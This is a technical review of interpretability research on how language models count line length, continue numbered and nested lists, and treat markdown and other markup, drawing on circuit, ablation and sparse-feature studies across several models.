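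Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's residual stream after the early layers for each character count from 1 to 150 since the last line break. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which vectors vary most. Six directions captured 95 percent of the variation. Within them, the averages form a long, twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three dimensions. Neighboring counts are close together on the curve, and a vector's position along the curve matters more than the vector's length.

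The heads' offsets help explain the bends. Each first-layer head writes almost along a straight line. In the invented example, the summed output moves in head A's direction between 4 and 8 tokens, and in head B's direction between 8 and 16. These two straight segments meet at a corner and form a crude curve, which more heads make smoother.

The researchers also described the curve with sparse features, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few features out of many. Ten features covered the whole range, each active over its own stretch of the line, such as 35 to 55 characters. The stretches get wider toward the end of the line, so the model probably counts more precisely near the beginning. Probes trained to read the exact count had a typical error of five characters.

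### Boundary heads

The count gives the current position in the line, but not how much room is left. Haiku stores the line width at the newline tokens, as the length of the line that has just ended. Later heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare this width with the current count. The query at the current token carries the count, and the key at the newline carries the width.

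A curve makes this comparison easy because a matrix can rotate it. As an idealised case, suppose that each character corresponds to a turn of 2 degrees around a circle. A count of 42 is then at 84 degrees and a width of 50 at 100 degrees. If the head's query matrix turns every count by another 16 degrees, the two vectors line up exactly when eight characters are left. For a count *c* and a width *w*, the query-key product is

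$$q_c\cdot k_w=\cos\big(2^\circ\,(w-c-8)\big).$$

The product depends only on the difference between the line width and the character count, so the same head works for a line of 80 characters. The product is 1 with 8 characters left and 0.72 with 30 left. If the head multiplies its products by 20 before the softmax, the newline's term is about 270 times as large with 8 characters left as with 30. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full.

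Representing the count and the width as plain numbers on a line would not work, because their product keeps growing as either gets larger and so has no peak where the two nearly match.

The real heads do something very similar. In Haiku's residual stream, the directions for a count and for the matching width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one boundary head applies its query and key matrices, the similarity is close to 1, and it is highest when the count is slightly smaller than the width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

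One boundary head still can't distinguish every distance. The invented head gives the same score with 0 characters left as with 16, since both are eight away from its peak. Gurnee and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a real head, whose output was similar with 5 and 17 characters left. Haiku resolves the ambiguity by adding the outputs of sets of about three boundary heads that peak at different distances. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but their sum forms a two-dimensional curve on which each distance has a different position.

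Near the end of the network, Haiku combines the space left on the line with the length of the next token. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, a classifier based on this boundary reached an AUC of 0.91, meaning that 91 percent of the time it scores a randomly chosen position where a newline is right higher than one where a newline is wrong. Part of the error comes from Haiku's uncertainty about the next word.

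### Changing the count inside the model

To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers set its main directions to zero in one early layer. The loss rose sharply where the next token was a newline but changed little elsewhere. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

The researchers also replaced the model's character count at the last two tokens of the aluminum text. In three neighboring layers, they subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they changed only the six directions that contain the curve. A similar replacement in the two directions that represent characters remaining also changed the prediction.

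This is better evidence than a probe's high R², but the researchers report these replacements for only one text. The replacements also change the summed output of many heads, so the evidence for what each head contributes comes from its weights and attention pattern.

The researchers first tried probes and patching but made little progress, partly because they hadn't thought to separate the count from the width and didn't expect the width to be represented only at newlines. They needed the sparse features to find the right quantities. Anyone looking for list depth could make the same mistake by probing every token if the model stores it only at bullets or line breaks.

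### Inputs that disrupt the count

Some of the heads involved in counting normally attend from one newline to the previous one. The researchers noticed that in code diffs, these heads instead attend to the string `@@`, which marks the start of a changed section and so might be a sensible place to start counting.

Gurnee and colleagues then inserted `@@` into the aluminum text without changing the length of the lines. The heads split their attention between the newline and the `@@`, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. In another test, they asked the model which of two lines was shorter. Inserting `@@` could also make it answer this question incorrectly, but not when the text after the `@@` was longer than the other line. This is what we would expect if the model restarted its count at the `@@`.

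The researchers inserted 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Without an insertion, the probability of a newline was 0.79. Most pairs lowered it somewhat but left the newline as the top prediction. A few, including `>>`, `}}`, `||` and `@@`, disrupted it badly, and most of these occur as delimiters in code. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

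That last result is a correlation. An unusual pair of symbols could also lead the model to treat the text as code, where line breaks follow other rules. Blocking the heads from attending to `@@` would show whether the misplaced attention causes the error, but the paper reports no such test.

### Open models and other delimiters

Claude's weights aren't public, so other groups have looked for the same mechanism in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tests several on prose wrapped at 150 characters. Gemma-2-9B predicted 77.9 percent of the newlines correctly, Pythia-410m 63.8 percent, and GPT-2 XL only 19.7 percent, although GPT-2 XL is much larger than Pythia-410m. T-Tech suspects the training data matters more than size. Probes recovered the character count best in layer 3 or later in every model tested, whereas in Haiku the count is already clear after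 the first two layers.

T-Tech also found a helix, with a period of about 155 characters in the three strongest models for which it was fitted. The period is close to the line width, so the helix may be an artifact of PCA, which tends to produce wave-like curves from any vectors that change smoothly over a range, with a period that depends on the length of the range. The shape alone is weak evidence of a special counting code, so interventions are more important.

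In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) removed the three directions that hold the curve in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B. This greatly increased the model's errors in placing line breaks, while removing three random directions had little or no effect. They also trained a small set of added weights to make the curve more regular, without giving the model the correct newline positions. This reduced the model's average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 for ordinary training on the newlines.

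But copying the improved curve into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so an imprecise count was apparently not the main problem. The training must also have changed something outside those three directions, since Todd and colleagues recovered much of the improvement by copying activations from later layers.

The reference point can also be a delimiter other than a newline. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct texts with two random strings of equal length, each enclosed in backticks, followed by the start of a third. The model tends to end the third string at the same length. When they replaced the activations at the first two strings' closing backticks with those from a text with shorter strings, the model usually ended the third string at about the shorter length. The activations at the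 closing backtick therefore encode the length of the string before it, just as those at the newline encode line width in Haiku.

Three heads in layer 18 of the Llama model read this length. As with Haiku's boundary heads, their keys for a given length line up with their queries at a matching position. The researchers searched ordinary text for places where these heads' combined output signals that an end is near, and found them in the cells of text tables, DNA sequences and the ends of tweets quoted in news articles. This suggests a general mechanism for reaching an expected length, though the search doesn't show that the model depends on the heads in each case.

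### Why line position is not nesting depth

The character count resets at every newline, so it cannot carry nesting depth from one line to the next. At the newline after "pear" in the shopping list, the count is zero, as it would be in any list at any depth. The model therefore has to use earlier lines to determine whether to indent again.

Heads that count characters since the last line break could help track list nesting. In the shopping list, the count is 1 at an outer bullet and 3 at a nested one, and a later head could look up these values on earlier lines. This is speculation, because the study used wrapped prose without indentation. A typical error of five characters would also be too large to distinguish the two bullets, although the count may be more precise so close to the newline. Even a perfect count would give only a line's indentation, not its nesting depth.

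Haiku also keeps some counts across lines. In markdown tables, Gurnee and colleagues found features for the row and column index at the vertical bars that separate cells, with a geometry similar to that of the character count. A row index is more like an item's index in a list than its nesting depth, and they did not trace the heads that compute it.

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves for bracket depth and Python indentation in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. For bracket depth, the averages for each depth lay close to a line, which Bassi and Tomar explain by saying that depth can be read from the token itself. This explanation can't be right in general, because the same opening bracket can occur at any depth. In the smaller Gemma model, the averages for depths 2 to 10 all pointed in nearly the same direction,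 and only depth 0 stood apart. Probes for depth were right 53 to 57 percent of the time on new tokens, well above chance (9 percent) but far below their accuracy of at least 99 percent on training data.

The results for indentation were better. Probes identified a line's indentation level about 94 percent of the time in all three models, and swapping three directions with those from a token at another level lowered their accuracy by 49 to 67 percentage points. However, Bassi and Tomar measured only probe accuracy, and they say the effect on the models' own predictions remains open. The whitespace at the start of the line could also be enough for a probe to identify the level.

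## Supplying the next item of a list

A model that has indented a new line correctly still has to write the item's marker. It can copy a bullet from an earlier line, but after "1." and "2." it has to write "3.", which may not have appeared in the text yet. Some attention heads turn a number into the next one, and they help the model continue numbered lists in ordinary text. Much less is known about how a head selects the number to increment, and in a nested list the right number depends on the nesting level.

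### Finding the last number and adding one

Suppose the model has reached the newline at the end of this list:

```
1. fruit
2. drinks
```

In a head that helps to produce "3", the queries and keys must direct attention to the "2" rather than to the "1" or a number inside an item, such as a quantity. The values and output matrix must then turn the "2" into a higher score for "3".

A head can get one of these right and the other wrong, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose that, for each number it attends to, a head adds 4 points times the attention weight to the next number and 2 points times the weight to the one after that. Any remaining attention goes to a sink.

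| Attention to "1" | Attention to "2" | Score for "2" | Score for "3" | Score for "4" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The head increments equally well in both rows, but in the second it promotes another "2" because it attends to the wrong marker.

### Successor heads

*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes attention heads that perform the incrementing step. These successor heads raise the score of the next token in an ordered series, so "Monday" leads to "Tuesday" and "1" to "2".

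Their test uses only the model's weights. They take a token *t*, pass its embedding through the first MLP, apply the head's value and output matrices (combined here as W_OV), and convert the result to token scores with the unembedding matrix:

$$\text{scores}(t)=W_U\,W_{OV}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E\,t)$$

To test a head on a token *t*, researchers estimated what it would write directly to the output if it put all its attention on *t*. The head passes if this output gives the successor of *t*, the next item in the series, a higher score than every other member. The test covered eight series, including the numbers from 1 to 200, number words, months and letters. A head's successor score is the share of tokens for which it passes. Heads that score above one half are called successor heads.

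"Successor Heads: Recurring, Interpretable Attention Heads in the Wild" reports heads that supply the next item in a sequence in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. GPT-2 Large has no such head. In Pythia-1.4B, head L12H0 scores eight times as high as the next-highest head.

One head can handle several series because the model's encoding of a token partly separates its place in a series from the series itself. Gould and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find ten features in the output of the first MLP, one for each last digit. The feature for 2 is active on "2", "32", "twelve" and "February". When they removed the feature for 5 from "fifth" and added the one for 7, L12H0 promoted "eighth".

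This kind of edit worked for 89 percent of the numbers in the twenties and 53 percent of the months when the new digit was higher than the old one. It often failed for lower digits because the head also favors numbers further ahead, like the invented head above. It didn't work for letters at all, so the increment from "a." to "b." may depend on other features.

### Numbered lists in ordinary text

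Gould and colleagues then examined what L12H0 does in passages from the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. They replaced the head's direct contribution to the final residual stream with its average and measured how much the prediction loss increased. Incrementing accounted for 38 percent of the head's total reduction in loss. The head also helped predict acronyms, repeated tokens, and numbers that only had to be greater than an earlier one.

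The test for numbered lists used 64 prompts in which the next token continues a numbering, such as "7" after item 6, "B" after "(A)", or "ii" after "(i)". On all 64, L12H0 raised the score of the correct token more than any other head.

This is good evidence that the head takes part in numbering lists. Gould and colleagues go further and call it necessary, but they report only how it ranks against other heads, not how often the model wrote a wrong number without it. The comparison also leaves out the MLPs. They didn't analyze how L12H0 finds the last number, or report whether any prompts came from a nested list.

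### How GPT-2 finds the last member

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) studied both steps in GPT-2 Small in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*. Their prompts put the members of a series among other words, as in "Kyle born in February. Anthony born in March. Madison born in". They pruned the model to the components it needed for the task, replacing the output of every other component with its average over prompts where the members were in random order.

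The table shows how much performance fell after removing one more head from the pruned circuit. Performance is the logit of the next member minus the logit of the last member in the prompt.

| Head | Apparent role | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | links members of the same kind | 28% | 19% | not reported |
| 4.4 | links neighboring members that are in order | 33% | 34% | 73% |
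| 7.11 | brings information about the series to the last token | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | attends to the latest member and promotes the next | 35% | 28% | 43% |

The researchers mixed scrambled numerals with months in the correct order to separate the roles of heads 1.5 and 4.4. Head 1.5 linked numerals to numerals and months to months. Head 4.4 linked only the months, so it responds to order and not just to the kind of token.

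Head 9.1 looks like a successor head. Given a numeral from 1 to 97, it put the next numeral among its five highest-scoring tokens 87 percent of the time, compared with an average of 3 percent across all heads. But when given a month, it doesn't output another month. Its top tokens for "August" include "eighth" and "ninth". The circuit still depends on this head for months as well as numerals.

Most of the incrementing seems to happen in the MLP of the same layer. The logit lens showed that the model usually didn't predict the right answer before this MLP, and removing the MLP reduced performance by more than 90 percent. Lan and colleagues suggest that head 9.1 may only strengthen the answer or act as a backup. In GPT-2 Small, attention's more important role may be to find the latest member and bring it to where the MLP can use it.

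The researchers found similar heads in Llama-2-7B. One, head 20.17, attends to the latest member, and removing it reduced performance on numerals by 57 percent. They also set about 80 heads from the model's month circuit to zero and asked it to list the months of the year. The output repeated February, skipped several later months and ended with August twice. The item numbers also stalled, running 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. This test used a single prompt and removed many heads at once, but when the researchers removed 86 random heads instead, the months stayed in order in 47 of 50 trials.

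### When the next item comes from another list

Some lists follow an order that appears only in the text. In Python, a docstring is a description placed inside a function, and it often lists the function's parameters in the order of the definition:

```
def port(self, load, size, files, last):
    """
    :param load: ...
    :param size: ...
    :param
```

*A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) traces how a small model without MLPs predicts the next word in a docstring. In its example the correct word is "files", which a general rule about numbers or letters could not supply.

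At the last `param`, head 1.4 attends to "size", the parameter on the previous docstring line. Here it acts as an induction head, which attends to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In the definition, heads 1.4 and 2.0 carry information about "size" forward, first to the comma and then to "files", so the position of "files" contains the information that "size" came before it. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 match this information with the "size" that head 1.4 attended to from the last `param`, attend to "files", and copy it.

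"Load" also follows a `param`, so something must make head 1.4 attend more to the more recent line. Head 0.4 probably provides the necessary position information. It spreads its attention almost evenly, so its weights shrink as the text gets longer, and later heads can use this to distinguish earlier tokens from later ones. When the researchers swapped head 0.4's attention patterns at "load" and "size", head 1.4's attention changed accordingly. Swapping the position embeddings had little effect.

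The model also seems to use a simpler rule that matches the third docstring line to the third parameter. Heimersheim and Janiak added extra parameters to the definition so that this rule would not work. The full model then got 56 percent of the prompts right and the eight heads they had identified got 42 percent, compared with 17 percent for guessing. The circuit explains a good part of the behavior, but use of the excluded rule would have been more direct evidence that the model tracks an item's index.

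### Choosing heads by their attention pattern

These three studies are early results on models from 2023 or before. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, June 2026) tested whether a method that finds heads by their attention gives consistent results in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP weights for each token.

Each prompt contained only a series of five items, such as five consecutive days. The last token was always the latest item, so a head that increments that item should attend from the last position to itself. Xu ranked heads by this self-attention, removed the top five, and compared the result with removing five other heads from the same layers, drawn at random ten times. The ranges in the table are standard deviations.

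| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top head's attention to its own position | 7% | 98% | 95% |
| Accuracy of the full model | 78.8% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
| Change without the top five heads, in points | −38.1 | −80.5 | −1.7 |
| Change without five random heads, in points | −21.0 ± 29.5 | −57.5 ± 18.1 | −21.3 ± 31.7 |

The top head in Pythia gives 91 percent of its attention to the previous token. It ranks first only because it gives almost none to the remaining positions. If it attended from "Friday" to "Thursday" and incremented that item, it would promote "Friday" again, so it probably does something else, such as passing along the earlier item.

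Removing the selected heads greatly reduced OLMo's performance, but all five are in the first layer, where removing almost any five heads does the same. In Pythia, the effect was within the range produced by removing randomly chosen heads. In OLMoE, removing the selected heads had less effect than removing random ones. Removing a group of heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy by 57.6 points in OLMoE and 28 points in Pythia.

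Xu didn't apply the value-output test that defines successor heads, so these results don't refute them. The OLMo heads are also in the first layer and run before the first MLP's output is available, so they can't work in the way Gould and colleagues describe. Strong self-attention in that layer may simply transform the current token's embedding, which is how Heimersheim and Janiak explain one head in their small model.

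The same problem came up in Xu's other tasks. In one, the model reads which city each of two people lives in, then completes a sentence about one of them. Xu selected five heads in Pythia that attended to the right city. Removing them raised accuracy from 49 to 86 percent, apparently because four of the five mainly attend to the first token and add something to the residual stream that interferes with the answer. Across four tasks and three models, no two combinations of task and model depended on the same type of head to a similar degree.

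Heads can also contribute to a task even if removing them barely changes accuracy. When OLMo had to complete a year with a later one, removing the selected heads changed accuracy by less than a point but reduced the lead of valid years over invalid ones by about 2 logits.

Selecting heads by their attention pattern may find only those that perform one step of a mechanism, even when the pattern is well chosen. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) compared heads found by intervention in a vision-language model with a published ranking of "gaze heads", which attend to the part of a picture the model is describing. The top 100 of that ranking contained 23 of the 32 heads that read from the picture, but only 4 of the 16 that relay the information and none of the 16 that determine the language of the answer.

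The name "successor" is also confusing. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) calls heads "successor-like" if they attend from a character to the separator before it, and says that this doesn't imply incrementing. In a list, a head could attend this way at every item without affecting the number.

### Returning to the outer list

Numbered items with details underneath are a common format for model output. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark for factual questions with lists as answers, uses a parser that expects numbered items at the top level and optional nested elements below them. When the nested part ends, the numbering has to continue from before it:

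```
1. fruit
2. drinks
   a. tea
   b. milk
3.
```

At the newline after "milk", the next marker could be "c." instead of "3." A head that increments can produce either one, depending on where it attends. Here is the invented head from above with two different attention patterns at that newline:

| Attention favors | "1" | "2" | "a" | "b" | Score for "3" | Score for "c" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
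| the latest marker | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| the latest outer marker | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.4 | 0.0 |

Head 9.1 in GPT-2 Small attends to the latest member of a series. If it did the same here, it would attend to "b" and give the wrong answer for the outer list. The heads that detect series might help by grouping "2" with "1" and "b" with "a", but they don't determine which series should continue.

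Lettering the sublist makes this case easier, because the two levels use different symbols. If the sublist had the items 1, 2 and 3, a head that incremented the latest number would promote "4" where the outer list needs "3". If the sublist had only the items 1 and 2, both levels would continue with "3", and the model could get the outer number right by accident.

After a sublist closes, the head has to find the latest marker in the outer list, so it must combine nesting level with recency. Attending to the innermost open element, as heads in tiny bracket models do, would not be enough, because it would point to the "1" that began the outer list.

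One hypothesis is that a model could number nested lists correctly by matching whitespace alone, without counting depth. An outer marker comes directly after a newline, while a nested one comes after spaces. An earlier head could write the preceding token to the residual stream at each marker, as the heads in the docstring circuit do at each parameter. A later head at a newline could then attend to the latest marker that also follows a newline, and a head at an indentation could attend to the latest marker that follows the same indentation.

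No published study seems to have tested how attention heads resume an outer list's numbering after a nested list. Lan and colleagues left even alternating sequences to future work. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) comes nearest. It examined how Qwen2.5-1.5B predicts sequences whose next token depends on a larger context. Without one head, a later induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose those from the right context. A head that could find list markers but not the right level would be expected to fail similarly in a nested list. However, the model in that study copies the "successor" from earlier in the text, whereas resuming a numbered list requires incrementing a number.

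## How heads and activations differ between markup and prose

A line that begins with a hyphen can be an item in a markdown list, a line of dialogue in a novel or a deleted line in a code diff. To continue the line correctly, a model has to identify which kind of text the line belongs to. In a list, the model also has to track the current position.

Researchers have found heads, weights and activations that respond to markup, but most of these findings show only that a model detects markup. No published study seems to have compared a model's attention heads one by one on the same text with and without markdown.

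### Detecting a format and tracking position in it

The shopping list shows how detecting a format differs from tracking a position. The table compares a signal that indicates a markdown list with the nesting depth.

| Position | Signal for a markdown list | Nesting depth |
|---|---|---|
| "fruit" | on | 1 |
| "apple" | on | 2 |
| "drinks" | on | 1 |
| "tea" | on | 2 |
| "tea" in the plain sentence "We need tea." | off | 0 |

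The list-detection signal and the nesting depth are both higher in a markdown list than in a prose sentence, so comparing markdown with prose would pick out a head that detects lists as readily as one that tracks depth. Only comparing positions at different depths within a list can distinguish the two heads, because the list-detection signal stays on while the depth changes.

### Where attention goes in novels

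Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend in prose, using 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. For each head, Oskin sorted the attention into twelve kinds according to the token that received it. About 60 percent of all attention went to sinks, which the shares below exclude. The table combines some of the twelve kinds and adds distant function words, the only kind of token that fitted none of them.

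| Tokens that receive the attention | Share |
|---|---|
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |
| Earlier matches for the current token, and their neighbors | 5.9% |
| Numbers and format tokens | 3.2% |
| Starts of sentences or paragraphs | 2.5% |
| The matching quotation mark or bracket | 0.1% |

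The last figure doesn't rule out a specialized head, even though it looks negligible. If every head had the same amount of attention left after the sinks, a head that put all of it on the matching delimiter at every token would contribute 1/1,024 of the total, or about 0.1 percent. A head that did so only when a quotation was about to end would contribute far less.

Single heads don't appear very specialized either. The median head gave only 23 percent of its non-sink attention to its most common target among the twelve kinds, and just one head attended almost entirely to one kind. At most 43 heads gave their largest share to numbers and format tokens, sentence starts or matching delimiters. But these figures are also averages over all tokens, so a head that matches quotation marks only at the end of a speech would look unspecialized.

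Oskin's census of novels provides a baseline, but novels contain plenty of dialogue and few lists or little nesting, so we can't tell from it how the same heads behave on markdown. Repeating the census on markdown would help, though comparing raw attention shares could mislead. If format tokens made up 3 percent of a novel and 15 percent of a markdown file, a head that spread its attention evenly would give them five times as much in the file without treating them any differently.

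Oskin also counts all newlines as sinks, so the shares exclude attention to them. In an early layer of Mistral-7B, the first newline of a passage has a residual vector about 700 times as long as the median token's, but later newlines have vectors of ordinary length. Claude 3.5 Haiku stores the line width at its newlines, so the census may leave out some of the attention that matters most for line structure.

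### The same content in different formats

A few studies have changed the appearance of text while keeping its content fixed, though they report averages and don't compare markdown with prose. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026), writing a target passage in alternating capitals raised its share of attention in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by up to 2.77 percentage points, and full capitals raised it by about 2. Tokenization may explain part of the increase. Unusual capitals tend to split words into more tokens, and a passage with more tokens can receive more attention even if each token gets no more than before.

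Tables are a closer parallel to lists. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) compares markdown tables with the same tables converted to HTML. The models gave slightly more attention to the HTML tables and spread it over more tokens, perhaps because HTML needs so many tags. In deeper layers, however, the internal representations of the two formats converged, and accuracy usually differed by only 1 to 2 percent. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) reports similar attention statistics for markdown and LaTeX tables. JSON tables had more formatting and more concentrated attention than either, probably because JSON repeats the column names in every row.

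These results suggest that models convert different notations into a more uniform representation as the text passes through the layers. They can't show how a head behaves without markup, because every version of the tables uses it.

*The Structural Attention Tax* (2026) proposes a way to separate the effects of format and content. Its framework splits the score that a query at position *i* gives to a token at position *j* into two parts:

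$$s_{ij}=s_{ij}^{\text{sem}}+b_j$$

The first part depends on the content of both tokens. The second part is a format bias that depends only on the token receiving the attention, such as a delimiter. A bias of 1 would multiply a delimiter's unnormalized attention weight by *e*, or about 2.7.

This kind of bias can explain why markup attracts attention, but it can't track nesting. It raises the score of the bullet before "apple" by the same amount whether the current token is "pear", where that sublist is still open, or "tea", where it has closed. To select the list that is still open, a head needs a score that depends on both positions. The framework would therefore have to count nesting as part of the content score, even though nesting is purely structural.

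### Heads that match delimiters

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) classified all 16 heads of a small model by what each one helps to predict. The model has two layers of eight heads and no MLPs, and its training text came from the Pile, which includes both prose and code.

For each head, the researchers replaced the output with its average and searched 100,000 text samples for the 1,000 tokens where this increased the loss most. They then sorted these cases automatically. A case counted as delimiter matching if it met two conditions:

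1. The next token contains a closing delimiter that belongs to an earlier opening one.
2. The text between the two delimiters is properly nested.

The program first checked whether the model could have copied the token from a repeated phrase, and only the remaining cases could count as delimiter matching. It then looked for other common word patterns. Wang and colleagues defined delimiters broadly, to include quotation marks, markdown asterisks and underscores, and word pairs such as "neither" and "nor".

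Three heads fell into the delimiter group. In the table, 1:5 means head 5 in layer 1, with both numbers counted from zero.

| Head | Cases that fit the rule | Typical delimiters | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:5 | 98% | brackets, quotation marks, markdown bold | mostly on the opening delimiter |
| 1:3 | 43.2% | word pairs, question words and question marks | mostly on the opening word |
| 0:7 | 23.4% | similar to 1:5 | more spread out |

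The ablation shows that the model uses head 1:5 to predict closing delimiters, but the 98 percent figure covers only the 1,000 places where the head matters most.

Wang and colleagues believe they are the first to find a circuit that recognizes a nested Dyck language in a transformer trained on natural language, but their classification doesn't quite support this. Its nesting condition applies to the text rather than the head, and a phrase with a single pair of brackets meets it. In most such phrases, a head could succeed by attending to the latest opening bracket, whether or not that bracket had already closed. A better test would be a text such as `(a [b] c`, where the latest opening bracket is square but the next closing bracket should be round.

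The researchers also estimated the heads' local learning coefficients on different kinds of text. This coefficient roughly measures how precisely a head's weights must be set to keep the loss low. The model's two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had nearly the same coefficient on the general training text, but 1:6 had a clearly higher one on code from GitHub. Consistent with this, the predictions that worsened most after ablating 1:6 involved punctuation and special characters more often than those that worsened most after ablating 1:7.

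On code, the two induction heads mattered more than the other heads in their layer, including the delimiter matcher 1:5. This may be because code is so repetitive that copying an earlier line also produces many of the closing brackets.

*Structural Inference* (2025) reports a similar contrast in a small model. It measures how strongly each head responds to a slight change in the mix of training text. One first-layer head stood out from the others when the mix shifted toward GitHub code, but not when it shifted toward legal text or Hacker News posts.

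These comparisons of individual heads show that heads can specialize in code. But code differs from prose in vocabulary, subject matter and amount of repetition as well as markup, so the comparisons can't show which of these differences a head responds to.

### Weights that respond to markup across several heads

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) looked for structure in the weights of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model they trained on the Pile. They found that the response to markup isn't confined to single heads.

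Each weight matrix was split into a sum of simple parts called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes another. The subcomponents were trained so that only a few matter for any given token. Removing any combination of the others should leave the model's output nearly unchanged, even when an adversarial search picks the most harmful combination. The whole model uses about 10,000 subcomponents. Most subcomponents of attention matrices span all the heads in their layer.

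One subcomponent in the second layer's key matrix is active on punctuation, brackets, newlines and some connecting words. It matters for 16 percent of tokens. Together with a query subcomponent that is active almost everywhere, it raises attention to earlier boundary tokens in most of the layer's heads. One head attends to boundaries many tokens back, while others mostly attend to recent ones.

A search for a single "boundary head" in this model would thus find only part of the mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the mechanism could help the model close brackets or remember whether a list uses bullets or dashes, but they didn't test this. It also resembles a format bias. The query is nearly always active, so the mechanism favors boundary tokens almost regardless of the current token, although distance makes a difference.

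The researchers then studied how the model completes `< u , v`. It gives the correct closing bracket, `>`, a probability of 0.547. To account for this prediction, they needed 158 subcomponents, including two in the second layer's attention output that illustrate the difference between detecting and tracking:

- The open-bracket subcomponent is active mainly while an angle bracket remains open, and also after a backslash.
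- The markup subcomponent is active on any markup, including HTML and other code, and to a lesser extent on LaTeX.

A query in the third layer helps the model find the opening bracket again. It receives a strong positive contribution from the markup subcomponent and only a small one from the open-bracket subcomponent. Recognizing markup may therefore help the model start looking for an open delimiter, which would make detecting markup a step toward tracking delimiters. This reading is tentative because it relies on estimated contributions for one prompt.

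Ablation showed which layers the prediction needs. The researchers removed the attention-output subcomponents that they had identified at the last token, one layer at a time:

| Layer affected | Probability of `>` |
|---|---|
| None | 0.547 |
| Second | 0.015 |
| Third | 0.02 |
| Fourth, except one subcomponent that mostly sets the scale of activations | 0.498 |

Without the third layer's contribution, the model still predicted some kind of closing bracket. The probability of `)` rose from 0.079 to 0.279 and that of `]` from 0.015 to 0.075. The third layer therefore seems to supply the bracket's type, while other parts of the model indicate that something is open.

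The researchers removed all the identified subcomponents of a layer together, so the results don't show how much the markup subcomponent or the open-bracket subcomponent contributes by itself. The prompt also has only one level of nesting, so a subcomponent that tracks depth would behave the same way as one that only detects whether any bracket is open. A prompt with two open angle brackets could distinguish them.

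### The same answers with and without markdown

The closest thing to a matched comparison of markdown and plain text comes from work on reward models. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. These models often give a higher score to a well-formatted answer even when a plainer one is more accurate. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the activations behind this bias and tried to suppress them.

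They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in markdown, then remove the markup without changing the words. They fed both versions to a reward model and used sparse autoencoders to convert the residual stream into features. For each version, they averaged every feature's activation over the tokens. The difference for pair *i* and feature *j* is

$$d_{ij}=\bar z_j(\text{markdown}_i)-\bar z_j(\text{plain}_i).$$

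The researchers wanted features with a difference that was both large and consistent, so they gave each feature the score

$$\text{score}_j=\frac{\bar\mu_j}{\bar\sigma_j+\varepsilon}.$$

Here μ̄ is the average difference over all pairs and σ̄ is its variance, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the features. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

This invented example has three features, four pairs of answers and an ε of 0.01. Feature A is active throughout any markdown text. Feature B is active only in nested lists, which two of the four answers contain. Feature C is active on the word "the".

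| Feature | Differences in the four pairs | Mean | Variance | Rescaled mean | Rescaled variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, any markdown | 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 33.3 |
| B, nested lists | 0, 0, 4, 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| C, "the" | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feature B has the larger average difference, but feature A scores much higher because it responds to every markdown answer. This scoring method suits Sun and colleagues' purpose of removing a general preference for formatting, but it would be a poor way to find features that track position. A feature for items at depth 3 would be inactive in most answers, so it would score low. Averaging over tokens also discards where in the answer a feature was active.

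The researchers set the ten highest-scoring features to zero and rebuilt the residual stream from the rest. Many reward models score near chance on the hard section of the RM-Bench benchmark because they rely on style. Across six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, the change raised accuracy on this section by an average of 7.3 percentage points, while overall performance held steady. The models must therefore have used some of the removed information in their scores.

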